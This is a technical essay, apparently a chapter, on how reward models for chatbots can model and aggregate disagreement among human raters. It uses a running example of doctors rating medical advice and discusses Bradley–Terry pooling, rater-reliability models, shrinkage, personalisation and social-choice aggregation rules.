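A standard reward model gives each answer one score, learned from everyone's ratings together. If some doctors on a panel think like Abara and others like Brandt, that score can't represent both views, even when the developer has good evidence that the difference is stable. Statisticians and AI researchers have built models that track who gave each rating. These models differ mainly in what they assume disagreement is.

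### What pooling hides

Most reward models trained on comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives answers A and B the rewards r_A and r_B, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A depends only on the gap between them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Solving for the gap gives the natural logarithm of the odds. If 80% of ratings favour A, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39.

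Suppose 1,000 doctors compare the two answers once each, and 800 choose A. Every doctor might waver and choose A with probability 0.8, or 800 doctors might always choose A and 200 always choose B. The fitted gap is 1.39 in both cases, and recruiting another 1,000 doctors would only make that estimate more precise. Inter-rater agreement doesn't help either, because two doctors picked at random agree 68% of the time in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the developer has to ask the same doctors again. About 68% of wavering doctors would repeat their choice, while all steady doctors would.

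Choices on other pairs give a weaker clue. If 200 steady doctors prefer home care, they will tend to agree again on similar pairs. To see this, the developer needs to know who made each choice, and *PEARL* (2026) points out that Anthropic's HH dataset doesn't record who did. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, cites a proof that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. A ranking helps because it ties several judgments to one person. Comparisons of every pair among three answers do the same if they are recorded under one doctor's name.

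Pooling can also rank the wrong answer first. Suppose doctors compare three answers equally often, preferring A to B 52% of the time, A to C 73% and B to C 95%. A wins most of its comparisons against each of the others, but the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first because B wins 71.5% of its comparisons overall and A only 62.5%. Ranking options by their total wins is a voting rule called Borda count, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning implicitly follows it.

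These percentages could come from doctors who all rank the answers A, B, C but hardly notice the difference between A and B. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that such uneven attention can make the pooled ranking wrong even with unlimited data. A hundred perfectly consistent doctors would also produce these percentages if 47 ranked the answers A, B, C, 27 ranked them B, C, A, 21 ranked them B, A, C and 5 ranked them A, C, B.

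*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range is a useful warning, but it may come from different values, lapses in judgment or different criteria. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds that comparisons alone can't determine both the average reward and its spread, since doubling every average and every spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged. It proposes also asking whether each answer meets a lower and a higher fixed standard. These two extra judgments make it possible to determine the spread, but not how much of it is noise.

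### Taste and randomness in choice modelling

Economists who study how people choose appliances, travel routes or fishing sites have the same difficulty. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, write a person's utility from an option as

U = α·x + ε/σ

where x is the option's features, α is how much she cares about each, ε is a random term and σ is larger for people who choose less randomly. Utility has no natural unit, so multiplying everything by σ changes nothing:

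U = (σα)·x + ε

A researcher who sees only choices can estimate the product σα, but not σ and α separately. Suppose one doctor's fitted weights are 2 for advising an appointment and 1 for explaining home care, and a colleague's are 1 and 0.5. The first doctor may care twice as much about both, or she may choose half as randomly.

"Randomly" here covers everything the model leaves out, so the colleague may also be perfectly steady but guided by a missing cue.

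Some researchers argue that much of the apparent variation in taste comes from some people choosing more randomly than others, and *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* develops a model that allows for both. Hess and Train reject the common claim that this model separates the two. In their example, the weights that appliance buyers give to rebates and to cheap financing correlate at 0.3. Buyers who respond to any incentive raise the correlation, and buyers who hate borrowing lower it. Differences in randomness also raise it, because they make all of a person's weights larger or smaller together. The 0.3 is the net result of these effects, and no model can separate their contributions. If a model allows for only one source of correlation, all of the correlation will be attributed to that source.

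Becker, Danaf and colleagues (2018) found in simulations that ignoring variation within a person biases the estimates when such variation exists.

The ratio between a doctor's weights is safer to compare than their size. Extra randomness shrinks all of a doctor's weights by the same factor, so it can't turn Abara's 1.5 and 0.5 into Brandt's 0.5 and 1.5. Numerical scores also help, because noise in the scores doesn't systematically shrink the weights in an ordinary regression. A doctor who uses only the middle of the scale will still have small weights, though.

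### Models with one true answer

The oldest family of rater models assumes that every item has a true label and that raters differ in how often they get it right. Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024), in *ARTICLE*, describe the first such model, which the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It starts with provisional true labels, such as the majority's, and uses them to estimate each rater's error rate. It then uses the error rates to weight the raters and revise the labels, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

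This procedure suits questions with a right answer, but it can be worse than majority voting when raters have stable differences in values. Suppose three doctors think like Abara and two like Brandt, and all five are perfectly steady. They split three to two on half of the pairs and agree on the rest. Starting from the majority's choices, the procedure estimates that three doctors are always right and two are right half the time. Someone who is right half the time on a choice between two answers provides no information, so the model gives those two doctors no weight and treats the majority's choice as certain even when the split is three to two.

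Later methods, such as GLAD and MACE, refine how they estimate rater reliability but still assume each item has a single true label. They remain in regular use. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) applied eight aggregation methods, including GLAD, MACE and Dawid and Skene's, to labels from six language models. It tested the results on 4,032 tutor remarks that experts had labelled by consensus.

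*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes the equivalent for comparisons. The model multiplies the gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a reliability γ for each rater, so a rater with a γ of zero chooses at random. Some versions allow a negative γ, for raters who deliberately choose the worse answer. If the five doctors split on three-quarters of the pairs, the two in the minority would match the supposed truth only 25% of the time and would appear to be choosing the worse answer deliberately. The model would then count their votes for home care as evidence in favour of appointments.

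*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) explains another ambiguity in signed weights. Reversing every reward and every rater's sign leaves the fit unchanged, but a model trained on the reversed rewards would pursue the opposite goal. If the panel were evenly divided, the developer would need information beyond the data to decide which side to call hostile.

Dutta and colleagues judge raters by their consistency. They give a language model ten of a person's labels, have it predict the rest, and remove people whose labels it predicts badly. This is an improvement because it protects a minority whose views are predictable. At one threshold, they kept about 70% of the raters in one dataset of offensive comments and 55% in another, and predicted political groups' opinions better than before. But their score doesn't measure whether a person would give the same comment the same label again. A person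 may be hard to predict because she is erratic, because ten examples are too few, or because her reasons are unusual. Removing people who are hard to predict also makes the remaining labels easier to predict, almost by definition.

### A rubric with personal weights

A developer can drop the assumption of one true answer by letting each rater weight the criteria of a rubric herself:

reward for a rater = her weight 1 × criterion 1 + her weight 2 × criterion 2 + …

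The criteria are cues, and estimating a rater's weights from her ratings is policy capturing. If she gives scores, the developer fits an ordinary regression. If she compares pairs of answers, the developer puts the difference between the two answers' rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives a logistic regression on the differences between the answers on each criterion. Missing and correlated cues cause the same problems as in any other policy-capturing study.

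Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, apply the method to language models as judges. They estimated how the European Court of Human Rights had weighted 45 features in 1,000 fair-trial cases, then compared those weights with the weights of ten language models deciding the same cases. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions and −1 when they are opposite. It ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. In a second study, on credit applications, DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had similar accuracy (52.5% and 48.3%), so accuracy alone would not have shown how differently they decide: DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%.

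With few ratings, noise can easily be mistaken for a preference. Suppose there are two cues, whether an answer advises seeing a doctor and whether it explains home care. A third doctor, Costa, values them equally. On average she gives 2 to an answer with neither, 3 to an answer with one and 4 to an answer with both, but each score also includes noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. She rates eight answers, two with each combination of cues.

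In this balanced set, Costa's weight on advice minus her weight on home care equals her average score for the advice-only answers minus her average for the home-care-only answers. Suppose she happens to give the advice-only answers 4 and 3 and the home-care-only answers 3 and 2. The difference is one point, the same as Abara's, so Costa appears to favour appointments just as strongly.

With this much noise, about 15% of doctors like Costa will show a difference of at least a point in either direction. In a panel of 20 identical, even-handed doctors, about three would seem to favor one side. If each rated 200 answers instead, the standard error of the difference would fall from 0.7 to 0.14, and a false difference of a full point would almost never occur.

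Most public datasets have closer to eight ratings per rater than 200. After filtering, *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) had a median of 7 comparisons per user from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and 22 from PRISM. In *EXACT* (2026), each of ten PRISM users got a personal reward model based on about 20 comparisons. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 59%, depending on the underlying language model, and guessing would give 50%.

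Personal reward models do better with more data. *TIGER* (2026) trained a separate reward model for each rater of research ideas, using 320 requests. On Claude Haiku 4.5's labels, the model trained on Haiku's ratings beat the one trained on GPT-5.6 Terra's by 9.0 percentage points. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the advantage was 8.4 points. These raters were language models, which may well be more consistent than people. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) used hundreds of annotations from each human annotator. In that study, a shared model given only the annotator's identity would have required fewer resources, but it distinguished people much less well.

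### Shrinking towards the group

Hierarchical models don't have to learn each rater from scratch. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) splits each judge's scores into a shared consensus and a personal deviation. In its example, B ranks above A in the consensus of three judges, but the coding expert among them prefers A, and the model preserves her disagreement.

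The usual way to estimate the deviations is shrinkage. A rater's estimate is a weighted average of what her own ratings suggest and what the group's suggest, and her own ratings get the weight

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is how much raters truly vary and V is the noise variance in her own estimate. Suppose doctors' true preferences for advice over home care vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.7. With eight answers, V equals τ², so ω is 0.5 and Costa's apparent preference shrinks from one point to half a point. With 200 answers, ω is 0.96, and a doctor who really has Abara's preference keeps nearly all of it. If doctors didn't truly vary, ω would be zero and everyone would get the group's weights.

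*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies shrinkage to ratings from 1,394 PRISM participants. A shared reward model scores each reply, and each participant has a slope and an offset that convert the reward into a score on that participant's 0–100 scale. With one slope and offset for everyone, the typical error on held-out scores was 25.5 points. Estimating them separately for each person reduced the error to 23.7 without shrinkage and 23.3 with it. Shrinkage helped more for people with few ratings. Without it, separate estimates needed 20 ratings per person to match the shared slope and offset. With it, they did better from five ratings, though worse at around three.

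Most of this gain comes from accounting for how high or low each participant tends to score. Shrinking only the offsets cut the error by 7.5%, compared with 8.6% for the full method. The method correctly predicted which of two replies a participant preferred 68.3% of the time, the same as the pooled version, because adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number can't change the order of two scores. It therefore captures differences in how people use the slider, but not in which replies they prefer.

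Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes to value differences because the variation far exceeds the rating noise. But this shows only that each rater's slope is stable, and a rater who uses the whole slider will have a steep slope whatever she values.

Shrinkage made predictions worse for 28% of participants. Raj warns that it pulls estimates hardest towards the average for people who gave few ratings, and recommends checking its effect on minorities. A doctor with an unusual but firm view would have to give many more ratings than her colleagues before the model reflected her view.

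### Groups of raters

Mixture models assume that raters belong to a few hidden groups, each with its own reward function. They estimate the reward functions and who belongs to each group together, pooling data from raters in the same group. *P-GenRM* (2026), which sorts PRISM users into prototypes, correctly predicted 65.2% of choices when groups were weighted equally and 65.3% when choices were weighted equally, so it was about as accurate for small groups as for large ones.

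It is harder to establish whether the groups are real. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) warns that such mixtures can be fundamentally hard to identify. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) simulated raters from known groups and tried to recover the groups. The method usually succeeded, but it failed when there were many groups with similar preferences or when noise dominated. A panel of doctors with similar training comparing two good answers could easily meet both conditions.

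Using known groups avoids that search, but it helps only if group membership is related to how people rate. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports its clearest gains from demographic groups on a safety dataset where raters agreed little, and results similar to other methods on politeness and toxicity. Raj tested six characteristics of PRISM participants. Only gender was detectably related to how they used the scale, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

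Dividing raters by professional training is more promising for expert panels. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which the experts all agreed with one another and the crowdworkers did too. The two pools gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these comparisons and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Small pools can be unanimous by chance, so these gaps may not all reflect a real difference between the groups. If each pool had two raters, and all four had the same preferences but followed them only 80% of the time, the pools would still name opposite winners on 11% of the pairs where both were unanimous. With three raters in each pool, the figure would be 3%.

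### Replacing the rater with her model

Once a developer has a good model of a doctor's judgments, the developer could use it instead of the doctor. Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping. The model can be more accurate than the doctor because it gives each piece of evidence the weight she does, without the noise in her judgments. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, compared clinicians with models of their judgments on a diagnostic task. The models were generally more accurate, even when he built them on a small set of cases and tested both on new ones.

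Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, measure the gain as the accuracy of the model (G × Re) minus the accuracy of the judge (r). Karelaia and Hogarth's averages of 0.81 for G and 0.79 for Re give a model accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges. Individual results vary a good deal. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's collection, the gain was 0.17 when psychology students forecast other students' grades, but −0.17 and −0.14 when clinical experts estimated intelligence from inkblot tests.

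A judge can beat her model by using information that the cues miss. Karelaia and Hogarth's figures for experts, combined with the overall averages for G and Re, imply that this information added about 0.06 to an expert's accuracy, while inconsistency reduced it by about 0.11. Her model would still be more accurate by about 0.05. For the two to tie, C would have to be about 0.32 rather than the experts' 0.17.

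All of this assumes an outside criterion, such as a grade or a diagnosis. Kaufmann and Wittmann found that bootstrapping worked better with objective criteria than with subjective ones, such as another expert's opinion. Headache advice rarely has an objective criterion. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* discusses a similar case, the use of equal weights to choose which bullet the Denver police should carry. A formula can make such a decision consistent, but that doesn't show that the weights are right.

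One sensible meaning of "better" is "closer to the doctor's own lasting opinion." If her retest correlation is ρ, a single rating correlates with that opinion at √ρ, and the model that captures her policy correlates with it at Rs/√ρ. The model is better than one rating whenever Rs is greater than ρ, provided that Rs comes from cases not used in the fitting. For the rater with 0.80 on both, the model and a single rating each correlate with her lasting opinion at 0.89, while the average of two of her ratings would correlate with it at 0.94. Hoffman's Judge 15 had an Rs above the retest correlation, so on those figures the model was better than a single rating.

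The average does not show what the model loses. If Abara and Brandt differ only over frankness, and the rubric has no criterion for it, their models will be identical. Replacing the doctors with these models would remove their disagreement from the training data along with their noise. The models would also miss rare dangers. A model that scores answers only on appointments and home care might give a 4 to the answer with the dangerous dose.

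### The held-out check

To check whether a doctor's personal model has learned something real, the developer should test it on ratings by that doctor that weren't used to fit it. The developer should compare it with the pooled model and another doctor's model, and judge all three against the first doctor's self-agreement.

The doctors in the earlier example repeat 68% of their choices, follow their stable preferences 80% of the time and have conflicting preferences on 22% of pairs. No model can be expected to predict more than 80% of a doctor's choices, and a perfect model of one doctor would predict 67% of another's. A personal model could therefore do up to 13 percentage points better. The table shows some possible results, as percentages of choices predicted correctly.

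| Her own model | Pooled model | Best possible | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 68 | 80 | Her own model has captured a stable difference |
| 67 | 67 | 69 | Little is left to explain except noise |
| 67 | 67 | 80 | Both models miss some of her stable opinions |
| 61 | 67 | 80 | Her own model has learned noise from too few ratings |

Without self-agreement, the middle two rows look the same.

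Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) did part of this check in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, using 27 experts and 307 product ideas. A language model predicted an expert's scores after seeing up to nine of that expert's other scores, or up to nine from other experts. They then listed the ideas that the expert and the model each scored above their own median, and measured overlap as the number of ideas on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Using the expert's own scores raised this overlap from 0.59 to 0.71 for technical validity and from 0.57 to 0.65 for market size. For innovativeness, however, other experts' scores worked better on a related measure, by 0.68 to 0.56.

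Hirota and colleagues conclude that the experts are consistent with themselves. The gains support this to some extent, since an expert's past scores couldn't help predict her other scores if they were pure noise. Using each expert's own median removes most differences in how high the experts score overall. The way an expert uses the scale may still contribute to the gains, because on a four-point scale the number of ideas above her median depends on how she spreads her marks. We don't know how consistently each expert scores, so we can't tell from the gains how much of the experts' stable opinion the model missed.

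*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found no gain from personal weights in two larger datasets. Its model gives each user the population's weights plus a personal deviation. Setting the deviations to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points in Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons from five countries. In both Community Alignment and PRISM, a user's own model predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen other user's model. For new users with only five comparisons, personal weights reduced accuracy by 1.2 points.

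Scarce data can't easily explain the result in Community Alignment. The 200 users there had a median of 225 comparisons, and even those with at least 250 showed no gain. Eldagla and colleagues also tested whether their method could find differences they knew existed. Among invented users with planted preferences, a user's own model beat another user's by 40 points. When they planted opposing preferences in PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

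But the invented users never contradicted themselves, because the researchers kept only pairs on which a user had a clear preference. The test doesn't show what the method would find among people who make the same choice 68% of the time when asked again. Eldagla and colleagues accept that real preferences may be weaker or take a form that their model can't represent. Their model predicted about 67% of choices in Community Alignment, and without repeated ratings nobody can tell whether that is close to the best accuracy possible.

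They also found a fault in the published code for LoRe, an earlier method for personal reward models. The code stored preferred answers as plain text but put rejected answers in brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer by its punctuation. After they corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%. Comparing each user's model with another user's helps guard against such faults, because a clue in the punctuation would raise both models' accuracy equally.

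A developer running the check should hold out whole prompts, so that no model is tested on answers it was trained on, and ideally a later session too. Raj's improvement fell only slightly, from 8.6% to 7.6%, when the test used each participant's later scores. With 15 held-out comparisons, the median in PRISM, one person's accuracy has a margin of error of about 24 points, so the developer needs to average the results across doctors. If the doctors' own models do better on comparisons, the reason can't be that some doctors give higher scores overall, but it could be that some consistently misread "helpful".

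## How each kind of disagreement should be aggregated

A personal model that passes the held-out check can predict what one doctor would say about an answer. But the chatbot still has to reply to the person with the headache, so the developer needs a rule for combining the judgments of doctors who disagree. The right rule depends on why they disagree. Averaging works very well on noise, but it doesn't help when doctors misread a criterion, and when they hold different values, it commits the developer to an ethical position.

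### Averaging out noise

Suppose one of two answers really is better, and each doctor picks it 80% of the time, with independent errors. All three doctors on a panel are right in 51% of cases and exactly two are right in another 38%, so a majority vote of three picks the better answer about 90% of the time. A majority vote of five is right 94% of the time. The gain is much smaller on close calls. If each doctor is right only 55% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 57% of the time and a vote of five 59%.

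The same is true of scores. In the earlier variance example, a single score typically differs from the average doctor's lasting opinion by 0.84 points. Averaging four scores from the same doctor reduces the error only to 0.72, while averaging one score from each of four doctors reduces it to 0.42.

Averaging can't remove errors that the doctors share. If the correlation between any two doctors' errors is ρ, the error variance of an average of *n* doctors, as a fraction of one doctor's, is

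ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

If doctors' errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging five doctors' ratings cuts the error variance to 36% of a single doctor's, instead of the 20% expected if their errors were independent. No panel, however large, gets below 20%. Having doctors work on different days and at different speeds may help more than adding another five who are rushing through the same batch.

The developer can train on each rater's choices without first settling each comparison by vote. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, a standard reward model trained on the individual choices ranks answers by their average value. Individual choices also preserve the difference between a 5–0 and a 3–2 vote, which a majority label loses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026)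 points out that many prominent projects still take the majority first. Answers are then ranked by how many head-to-head majorities they win, which is known as the Copeland rule.

### Averaging values

Now suppose Abara's and Brandt's scores have no noise and differ only because the two doctors value different things. The mean of their scores still correctly estimates the panel's average. In the week-one table, Abara gives answers 1, 3 and 4 scores of 5, 4 and 3, and Brandt gives them 3, 4 and 5. The mean for each answer is 4, so the three answers tie, even though neither doctor thinks they are equally good.

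Jafari and colleagues raise this objection about their three psychiatrists, arguing that an averaged label reflects no psychiatrist's actual judgment and that averaging is a policy choice with consequences for patients. They are right that averaging is a choice, but it matters less than they suggest that nobody holds the average view, because a compromise can be sensible even if it is nobody's own view. Sometimes someone does hold the average view. Averaging Abara's and Brandt's weights gives 1.0 for advising a doctor and 1.0 for explaining home care, which is how Costa, the even-handed doctor, already judges.

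A developer who maximises the mean assumes that a point from Abara is worth the same as a point from Brandt, and that a gain for one side makes up for an equal loss to the other. More egalitarian rules don't make the second assumption. Nash welfare multiplies the scores, giving answer 3 a product of 16 and answers 1 and 4 a product of 15 each. A maximin rule compares only the lowest score for each answer and also favours answer 3, by 4 to 3. All these rules use the same ratings, so the ratings can't be used to determine which rule is right.

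Majority vote is harsher on the losing side. If 60% of doctors prefer answers that recommend an appointment, majority labels favour the appointment every time, and the chatbot learns to recommend one to everybody. Training on individual votes may not prevent this. A 60:40 split gives a Bradley–Terry gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. In the idealised account that Halpern and colleagues give, reinforcement learning then changes the model's answers as follows:

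new probability ∝ old probability × e^(k × reward)

Here *k* measures how strongly the training shifts the model. Suppose the model originally recommended an appointment half of the time. After training, it will recommend one 60% of the time if *k* is 1, in line with the doctors, and 98% of the time if *k* is 10.

### Differences to repair first

The developer should remove some stable differences between doctors before combining their ratings. Level differences, where some doctors consistently score lower than others, are the easiest to remove. If the doctors all rated similar answers, the developer can subtract each doctor's average from that doctor's scores, after checking that low scorers aren't objecting to chatbots giving this kind of advice at all. This correction matters most when doctors rate different answers, because without it an answer loses points for being assigned to a strict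 doctor. Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem because a doctor who is strict about both answers still has to pick one.

Misread criteria, factual errors and different imagined users need the repairs described earlier and then new ratings, because combining the old ratings doesn't fix these problems. If two doctors interpret "helpful" differently, the mean of their scores doesn't measure helpfulness in either sense. If three of five doctors trained before a guideline changed, a majority vote will favor the old guideline. If doctors imagined different users, the chatbot may need to learn to ask about age and history before it gives advice.

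When a doctor finds two answers about equally good, the developer should let her report a tie and count it as half a win for each. A forced choice would record her indifference as a preference. A tie differs from an even split between doctors with strong opposing views, although each answer gets half the votes in both cases. Halpern and colleagues explain that the developer cannot distinguish these situations from a single comparison per rater, and so cannot know whether a broadly acceptable third answer would be an improvement. Two comparisons per rater are enough under mild assumptions, provided the developer records which rater made each one.

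### The voting rule inside a reward model

A developer who pools everyone's comparisons and trains a standard reward model has already chosen an aggregation rule, the Borda count, which ranks each answer by its share of wins against the alternatives. If an answer's predicted share of wins is lower than its actual share, raising its reward improves the fit, so training continues until the two match. A higher reward always means a higher predicted share, so the rewards rank the answers in the same order as their actual shares of wins.

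The Borda count doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including this information lowers the welfare of each of these users by one point, while the 20% who need it gain 50 points each. Including it raises average welfare by 9.2 points but loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Discounting strong preferences can also be useful, because giving them full weight would let a few people with extreme preferences dominate.

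Borda tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. That may be welcome for medical advice, though critics say it rewards blandness. However, adding a near-copy of an answer can change the winner. Suppose 60 doctors prefer an appointment answer to a home-care answer and 40 prefer the reverse, so the appointment answer wins. Now add a clumsier paraphrase of the home-care answer, which every doctor ranks just below the original. The appointment answer still wins 60% of its comparisons, but the original home-care answer now wins 70%, because it gets 40% against the appointment answer and 100% against its own paraphrase. This matters in AI training because language models constantly produce paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives an answer less weight the more similar answers there are, but the developer then has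 to decide which answers count as similar.

Raters can also gain by misreporting. A doctor who wants the aggregate to favor home care could rank an answer that recommends an appointment below a home-care answer she knows is worse. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions the Median-of-MLEs, a method that approximately removes this incentive. The risk seems modest for doctors who see a few hundred random pairs, and larger for a professional body that supplies a whole panel.

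Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much welfare a method can lose when it sees choices but not strength of feeling. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method delivers, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably a rater's choices follow hers. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

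(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1)

At β = 1, a rater with the strongest possible preference follows it 73% of the time, and the limit is 1.08. At β = 5, she follows it 99% of the time, and the limit is 2.5, so users might get only 40% of the welfare they could have had. Steadier raters make the worst case worse because a doctor who never changes her choice shows which option she prefers but not how strongly. If she sometimes changed it, that would show she doesn't mind very much. Gölz and colleagues note that many repeated comparisons from one person would reveal her utilities, which gives the developer another reason to collect repeats.

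Standard RLHF can do at least about twice as badly as this limit when β is high, and exponentially badly when training has to keep the model close to its original behaviour. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote. But it doesn't protect minorities. If one answer beats every other by 60 to 40, and nothing limits how far the model may move from its original behaviour, it will always give that answer.

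In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF as "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner". One of them, Nika Haghtalab, also worked on the original result. They analyse a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards, and concentrate on the mismatch between the answers that raters compare and those the model gave before RLHF, so the developer would be sensible to have doctors compare answers from the model it is about to train. Even if RLHF maximises average welfare reasonably well, the developer still has to decide whether average welfare is the right goal.

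### Keeping the split in the data

A distributional label gives the model the share of doctors who prefer the appointment (60%) instead of a single winner. The developer should first correct the raw vote for noise, as the disagreement deconvolution does.

Some evidence suggests that models can use this information. *Distributional Preference Learning* trained reward models on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply, a standard model preferred the harmful reply 25.1% of the time. A model that estimated a range of scores for each reply and judged the reply by the bottom of that range did so 13.4% of the time. It was slightly less accurate on ordinary helpfulness comparisons (66.2% compared with 68.2%). The raters had different instructions, though, so the result doesn't show that the method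 works as well when raters have different values.

The percentage of raters who favor each view also doesn't determine what the chatbot should say. It could present both views, or choose one at random in proportion to their support. Random choice preserves the split across all users, but it's hard to justify to a patient whose advice depended on chance.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, object that a percentage doesn't show who disagrees or why. Their system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new item. A practitioner then chooses the makeup of a jury by characteristics such as gender, race or politics. A medical developer, for example, might reserve six seats for emergency doctors and six for family doctors. The system draws matching raters and averages their predicted labels. It does this for 100 juries and takes the median of the averages.

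In their test, juries designed by 16 online moderators changed 13.6% of decisions about whether comments were toxic, compared with a standard classifier. As they should, the changes fell more often on contested comments. Pairs of raters disagreed 46.4% of the time on comments whose verdict changed and 37.2% on the rest. The average error in predicting the jurors' own ratings fell from 1.05 to 0.62 points. But the standard classifier was a different model, so its verdicts might have differed even from those of a jury with the dataset's original mix of raters. Running that jury would show how much of the 13.6% comes from the moderators' choice of jurors. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from level differences, since Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple offset for each rater greatly improved predictions.

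The main objection is that somebody has to choose the jury. Gordon and colleagues accept that a practitioner could exclude a relevant group or seat prejudiced jurors, and want organisations to publish the jury's composition. Choosing categories for experts is also difficult. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts declare their clinical framework before rating. But the psychiatrists' described outlooks predicted their scores poorly, so captured weights seem a safer basis for allocating seats.

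### Different answers for different people

Suppose two equally common groups of users each value a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any rule that treats all users the same gives an average value of 0.5, while a chatbot that knows each user's group can reach 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this example to introduce an algorithm that adapts its answers to groups, including overlapping ones, from one comparison per user. The algorithm aims to ensure that, within every group, no fixed mix of answers would beat the answers members receive by more than a small margin.

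In a test that used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, the method's distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This means the group got roughly 93% of the value of its best fixed choice, instead of 78%. The method works best when the members of a group share a favourite. It can't improve on the general limit when group membership is unrelated to preferences.

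Doctors, unlike coffee drinkers, are rating something meant for other people. Even if the developer can identify Brandt's school of opinion perfectly, her ratings don't show which patients should get that school's advice. Patients could choose for themselves, but Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow what people hear and reinforce what they already believe. A patient who is afraid of hospitals may well choose the school that is less likely to send her to one.

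Maximin keeps a single policy and chooses the answer that is best for the group that likes it least. It suits cases where a tolerable compromise exists, as answer 3 does for Abara and Brandt. Critics usually object that it gives a small or extreme group a near-veto. It is also sensitive to noise. If ten doctors agree completely but each score has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the lowest of their ten scores will on average be 0.77 points too low. Differences in level also distort the minimum. Psychiatrist C's near-constant 2 for boundaries would usually be the lowest score, so C's rule would determine the result almost alone. The developer should therefore correct for level and compare group averages, and never take the minimum of individual ratings.

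### Writing the rule down

Another approach is to settle the trade-off in a written policy, so that raters don't each apply their own. In *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024), the public says which outcomes and values matter, and experts predict which behaviour will achieve them. This division is meant to keep factual disagreements from being mistaken for disagreements about values.

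They tried this on three kinds of mental health question. Members of the US public and seven experts produced lists of good outcomes, bad outcomes and values, which 96–98% of the public supported. Support was at least 92% in every segment by age, religion, political party and other characteristics. Experts then wrote 9 to 27 rules for each kind of question, and GPT-4o checked replies against them. Across 65 replies, its scores correlated at 0.84 with experts' assessments of how well the replies met the objectives.

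The high support is encouraging, but the process kept only objectives that already had more than 75% support, and broad objectives are easy to endorse. Almost everyone wants the chatbot both to catch haemorrhages and to avoid frightening people. Abara and Brandt disagree about how to trade one against the other, and a list of shared objectives doesn't settle that. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for shared aims and left conflicting ones to later work. A developer could give the public the doctors' estimate of the risk and ask how many needless appointments are worth accepting to prevent one missed case.

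Experts can also draft the policy. In *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025), 22 mental health and legal experts wrote rules in small groups and tested them on a model as they went. Of the statements they wrote with the full version of the drafting tool, 51.9% contained something not found in published policies such as OpenAI's Model Spec, compared with 18.2% of those written with a simpler version. One legal group proposed that a chatbot should answer "what can I do" questions and refer "what should I do" questions to a lawyer. The experts still disagreed on other questions, including whether a chatbot should ever act like a therapist.

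Feng and colleagues also observed that participants rarely challenged each other, perhaps out of politeness towards new colleagues. A policy drafted this way can therefore hide a value difference just as an average can. A private vote on each clause would expose it. The sessions lasted 90 minutes and could easily have run longer, so this method takes a lot of time, but a developer needs it only for the trade-offs that keep dividing the panel.

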